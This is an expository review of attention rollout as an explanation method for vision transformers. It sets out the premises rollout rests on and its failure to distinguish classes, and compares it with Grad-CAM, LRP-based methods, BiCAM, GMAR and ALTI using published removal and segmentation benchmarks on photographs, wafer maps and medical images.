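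Some models don't suit rollout. The Swin Transformer restricts attention to small windows and merges each two-by-two block of tokens into one between stages. Its attention matrices therefore differ in size from stage to stage, so a program can't simply multiply them together. Swin also has no CLS token whose row could serve as the map. One could add matrices to represent the merging and average the final rows, but this would require assumptions that Abnar and Zuidema never tested.

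Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) studied defects on semiconductor wafers in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They applied rollout to a small Vision Transformer and Grad-CAM to a small Swin model, because Swin ends with a spatial grid of features that Grad-CAM can use. For their 64-by-64-pixel images, that grid had only four cells, while the Vision Transformer's rollout map had 256.

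## Whether a rollout map explains a model's prediction

A rollout map summarizes where a model's attention weights lead. To read it as an explanation of a decision, one has to accept four premises:

1. An attention weight measures how much information one token passes to another.
2. These amounts combine linearly from layer to layer, so multiplying the matrices gives the total.
3. All heads in a layer count equally.
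4. The information that reaches the final CLS vector is what decides the class.

### What the premises leave out

The first premise leaves out the value vector that each token passes on, which is a learned transformation of the token's own vector. The attention weight only scales this value vector, so a patch with a lower weight can contribute more than one with a higher weight. For example, a patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a patch with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.2. Chefer and colleagues called it "myopic" to reduce an attention head to its weights, and objected that doing so also leaves out the model's other layers, such as the feed-forward networks.

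A vision transformer is only partly linear: the averaging step is linear if the attention weights stay fixed, but the feed-forward networks and normalisation steps are not. The weights also depend on the input, so covering one patch makes the model recompute the weights for all the others. Rollout's matrix product describes a single run of the model but doesn't predict what the model would have done without a given patch.

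*GMAR* disputes the third premise, arguing that some heads pick up information that matters for the task while others are redundant, and that averaging dilutes the useful ones. In ViT-L/16, which has 16 heads per layer, a head that the classifier depends on gets the same one-sixteenth weight as a head that makes no difference.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A classifier typically multiplies the final CLS vector by a separate set of weights for each class, so the same information can raise one class's score and lower another's. Rollout stops before the classifier and its entries are never negative, so it gives the same map for every class and can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

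### A photograph of a dog and a cat

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the model answers "dog". Rollout assigns 40% of the CLS row to the dog's patches and 40% to the cat's. The dog's patches add 4 points to the score for "dog" and take 1 point from the score for "cat", while the cat's patches add 4 points to "cat" and take 1 from "dog". Covering the cat would therefore make the model more confident in "dog", and an explanation of the answer should show that the cat counted against it. The rollout map highlights both animals equally, and it would be the same map if we asked about "cat".

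Chefer and colleagues compared maps for real photographs that each showed objects from two classes. Apart from their own method, only Grad-CAM produced different maps for the two classes, and they found its maps unconvincing. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, used a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. Their method, BiCAM, marks the elephant as supporting evidence and the zebra as opposing evidence for the class "tusker", and reverses the two for "zebra".

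*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) measured how much each method's ranking of patches changes between the predicted class and the runner-up. Rollout scored 0.000 on all four sizes of Vision Transformer because its formula doesn't depend on the class.

A rollout map isn't specific to a class, but this matters less when an image contains only one labelled object. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies rollout to CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, on the grounds that the map is still informative in such cases. Rollout is a reasonable way to check whether a model drew on the bird or the branch, but it doesn't show which features separated one species from a similar one. The paper adds a gradient-weighted version of rollout for class-specific evidence.

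### Removal tests and segmentation tests

One of the two main ways researchers test a map is a removal test. They rank the pixels or patches by the map, cover them in steps from the highest ranked down, and plot the model's accuracy or its confidence in the class. If the model relies on the highest-ranked parts, the curve falls quickly, so a smaller area under it, often called the deletion score, is better. Other versions remove the lowest-ranked parts first, or start from an empty image and insert the highest-ranked parts first. For these, a larger area is better.

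In a segmentation test, researchers compare the map with an outline of the object. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the map and the object overlap divided by the total area they cover together. This measures how well the map matches the object, but the model may have used other parts of the image. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly.

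### The comparison by Chefer and colleagues

Chefer and colleagues published the first large comparison on images in a 2021 conference paper. Their method uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts at the output with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others. It passes this relevance back through every layer, dividing it among the inputs according to their contributions and keeping the total constant. The method then weights the attention heads using these relevance scores and the gradients of the class score, and multiplies the layers as rollout does.

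One test ran ViT-Base on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with between 10% and 90% of the pixels covered. A segmentation test used 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects, and a pixel counted as highlighted if its value was above the map's mean.

| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Mean IoU (higher is better) |
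|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| The same, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |

Rollout beat raw attention and Grad-CAM on all three measures. Partial LRP, an older method that stops at the last attention layer, did slightly better than rollout on two of them. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, so its poor scores may be partly due to how Chefer and colleagues adapted it to a transformer.

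The method in the last row skips rollout's multiplication step and uses only the last layer, with relevance and gradients in place of plain attention weights. It still beat full rollout by 4.5 points of overlap. Multiplying the layers added about two more points, so most of the improvement came from better scores within a layer.

### Newer tests on photographs

BiCAM multiplies each patch's value vector by the gradient of the class score, weights the result by attention and sums over the last 8 of 12 layers, keeping negative values. Su and Luo tested it on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet and with two-class images from VOC and COCO, which contain everyday scenes. They set the 196 patches to zero one at a time, once starting with the most relevant patch and once with the least relevant. Their score is the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve, and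 higher is better.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout scored 70% as high as BiCAM on ImageNet, but only 32% as high on the two-class VOC images. Rollout's score fell on both two-class datasets while the class-specific methods' scores rose. The example of the dog and the cat would lead us to expect this, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

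In Su and Luo's segmentation test on ImageNet, rollout had an IoU of 0.36 and Chefer and colleagues' method had 0.20, the reverse of the earlier order. The threshold probably explains much of this. Su and Luo counted a pixel as highlighted only if its value was at least halfway up the map's range. By that standard, 91% of the area highlighted by Chefer and colleagues' method lay on the object, but it covered only 22% of the object.

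The ranking of the methods also changes with model size. Jo and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs to compare rollout, Chefer and colleagues' method and a new method of their own, which strengthens paths between patches with high Grad-CAM scores before multiplying the layers. On ViT-Base, the deletion scores (lower is better) were 0.397 for rollout, 0.309 for Chefer and colleagues' method and 0.249 for the new one. But Chefer and colleagues' method did worse than rollout on ViT-Large (0.609 against 0.564), and the new method did worse than rollout on the smallest model (0.200 against 0.187).

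Rollout doesn't always outperform raw attention on images either. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a system that sends only an image's most relevant patches to a server for classification. Choosing the patches by rollout gave lower accuracy than choosing them by last-layer attention, except when the system sent only a small fraction of the patches. Applying rollout to a selected range of layers estimated relevance better than either method.

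In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, seven of them transformers. They could compute rollout on only one transformer, ViT-B/16. Rollout's maps were consistently stable, meaning small changes to the image changed them little, but they located objects poorly. Stability alone is weak evidence that a map explains a prediction, since a map unrelated to the model could also be stable.

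### Industrial inspection

Rollout's best recent result comes from Jia and colleagues' study of semiconductor wafers. They trained a small Vision Transformer, ViT-Tiny, to sort wafer maps into nine classes, then set the highest-ranked pixels to zero and tracked the probability of the predicted class. Rollout's deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.221. Grad-CAM on the same model scored 0.492, about the same as removing pixels at random (0.480). Over three training runs, rollout averaged 0.211 and last-layer attention 0.367, so combining the layers helped.

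Jia and colleagues attribute this to what they call native readout, meaning that rollout uses the matrices that route information as the model runs, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients. They acknowledge that the model never averages its heads or multiplies its attention matrices, and that native readout doesn't guarantee the best explanation. RISE, which covers the image with 4,000 random masks and records the model's response to each, scored 0.093.

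Their argument is a fair reply to the claim that a rollout map has no connection with the model's computation, but not to the objections about value vectors, opposing evidence or class. Much of the problem with class doesn't arise in the wafer task, because each wafer has one label and the test concerned only the predicted class.

The result also depended on how the team removed pixels. When they blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score rose to 0.693, and ViT-Tiny with rollout fell from first to third among four networks. The other three used Grad-CAM. Zero stands for the background on a wafer map, so setting pixels to zero removes a defect, while blurring may leave traces of it.

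The advantage also disappeared on MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial objects. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to separate defective items from good ones and tested the maps on 200 defective items. Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion score, 0.770, compared with 0.413 to 0.671 for Grad-CAM on the other three networks and 0.656 for RISE on the same ViT-Tiny. Yet rollout's maps overlapped most with the defects, with an IoU of 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM, so an inspector looking at the heatmaps would probably have trusted rollout most.

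### Medical images

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. To find out how much of the gradient-based methods' advantage comes from using the class as an input, they made a second version of each of those methods that uses absolute gradients and averages the maps over all three classes.

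| Deletion score (lower is better) | Class-specific | Averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |

Plain rollout scored 0.413, last-layer attention 0.407 and a random order 0.512. Rollout was well behind the best class-specific methods, but about level with gradient-weighted rollout once averaging had removed that method's information about the class. On this task, the fourth premise seems to have hurt rollout more than the other three did. The evidence is limited, because the model was right on only 57% of 116 test scans and averaging may have damaged the gradient-based maps in other ways.

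Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient-weighted rollout on blood cells and breast ultrasound. They conclude that Grad-CAM is consistently better, but gradient-weighted rollout had better deletion scores in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, including the standard Vision Transformer on blood cells, where it scored 0.42 and Grad-CAM 0.60. Grad-CAM had better insertion scores in six of the eight. They didn't test plain rollout, so the study isn't evidence for or against it.

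In *TransUNet-GradCAM*, Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025) tested plain rollout on a model that outlines foot ulcers. The model has a six-layer transformer between convolutional layers, and it labels pixels instead of choosing a class for the whole image. Grad-CAM placed 87% of its weight inside the wound, against 10% for rollout. In a removal and insertion test on 200 images, rollout was slightly more faithful than Grad-CAM (p = 0.038, with a small effect). However, a model trained without the transformer outlined wounds just as well. Rollout describes only the transformer, so even a faithful rollout map leaves out the convolutional layers, which account for most of the model's performance.

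### Problems with the removal tests

Covering part of an image creates a picture unlike those the model saw in training, so the model may react to the covering itself. When Poolpol and colleagues filled patches with an extreme dark value, the deletion scores for all the class-specific methods were between 0.346 and 0.358, and random removal scored 0.355, so the test could hardly separate any method from chance. They preferred to block the patches inside the transformer's attention calculation, which separated the methods much more clearly.

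*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports a similar problem from 6,000 explanations of a Vision Transformer, scored with nine different fills. The deletion ranking depended too much on the fill to be reliable, and even the insertion ranking was slightly unstable.

Deletion scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and small differences within one paper are weak evidence. Rollout's large deficit on two-class images is stronger evidence, though Su and Luo tried only one fill. The objection that rollout gives every class the same map follows from the formula and doesn't depend on these tests.

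### Which objections the variants meet

Several methods keep rollout's multiplication and change what goes into it.

| Method | Value vectors | Feed-forward networks | Unequal heads | Evidence for and against | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAR | No | No | Yes | No | Barely |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | Keeps only evidence for | Yes |
| ALTI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

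GMAR weights heads by their gradients, which addresses the objection that rollout counts them equally. But it uses absolute gradients, which discard the sign, and a single weight per head can't separate the dog's patches from the cat's if the same head attends to both. In *GMAR*'s own test, on ViT-Large with small images from 200 classes, the better of its two versions lowered the deletion score from 12.17 to 10.62. Jo and colleagues found almost no difference from rollout on ViT-Base (0.396 against 0.397), and GMAR's class sensitivity also rounded to 0.000. The MRI results are consistent with this, since averaging over the classes left GMAR's score almost unchanged.

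Gradient-weighted rollout, the class-specific option in vit-explain, goes further by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. That gradient measures how the class score would change if a token attended slightly more to a given patch, so it depends on the patch's value vector and on every later layer. But the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and the method discards negative products. In the dog and cat example, it could highlight the dog, but it wouldn't show that the cat counted against the answer. BiCAM would show this, but it adds the layers instead of multiplying them.

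ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues proposed for text models, replaces the attention weights. It splits the output of each attention block into one vector per input token, including the effects of the value vectors, the residual connection and normalisation. The closer a token's vector is to the block's full output, the larger its contribution. ALTI therefore doesn't have to assume that the residual connection always contributes half the total. It then multiplies the matrices of contributions. In a removal test with BERT on movie-review sentences, deleting the words ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.317 on average, against 0.074 for rollout and 0.223 for the best gradient method. But ALTI doesn't cover the classifier, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain individual classes.

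*SkipPLUS* treats rollout as a way to combine layers for any method that produces a token-by-token matrix for each layer. Its experiments suggest that multiplying these matrices can itself make the maps worse. ALTI sets some contributions to zero, and on a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches, multiplying its matrices gave almost empty maps that scored worse than random. ALTI was competitive on another model, EVA Large. To avoid the problem, *SkipPLUS* calculates a separate map from each starting layer in the second half of the network and adds the maps together. With DecompX, a newer method from text analysis, this gave the best results on most of the paper's tests.
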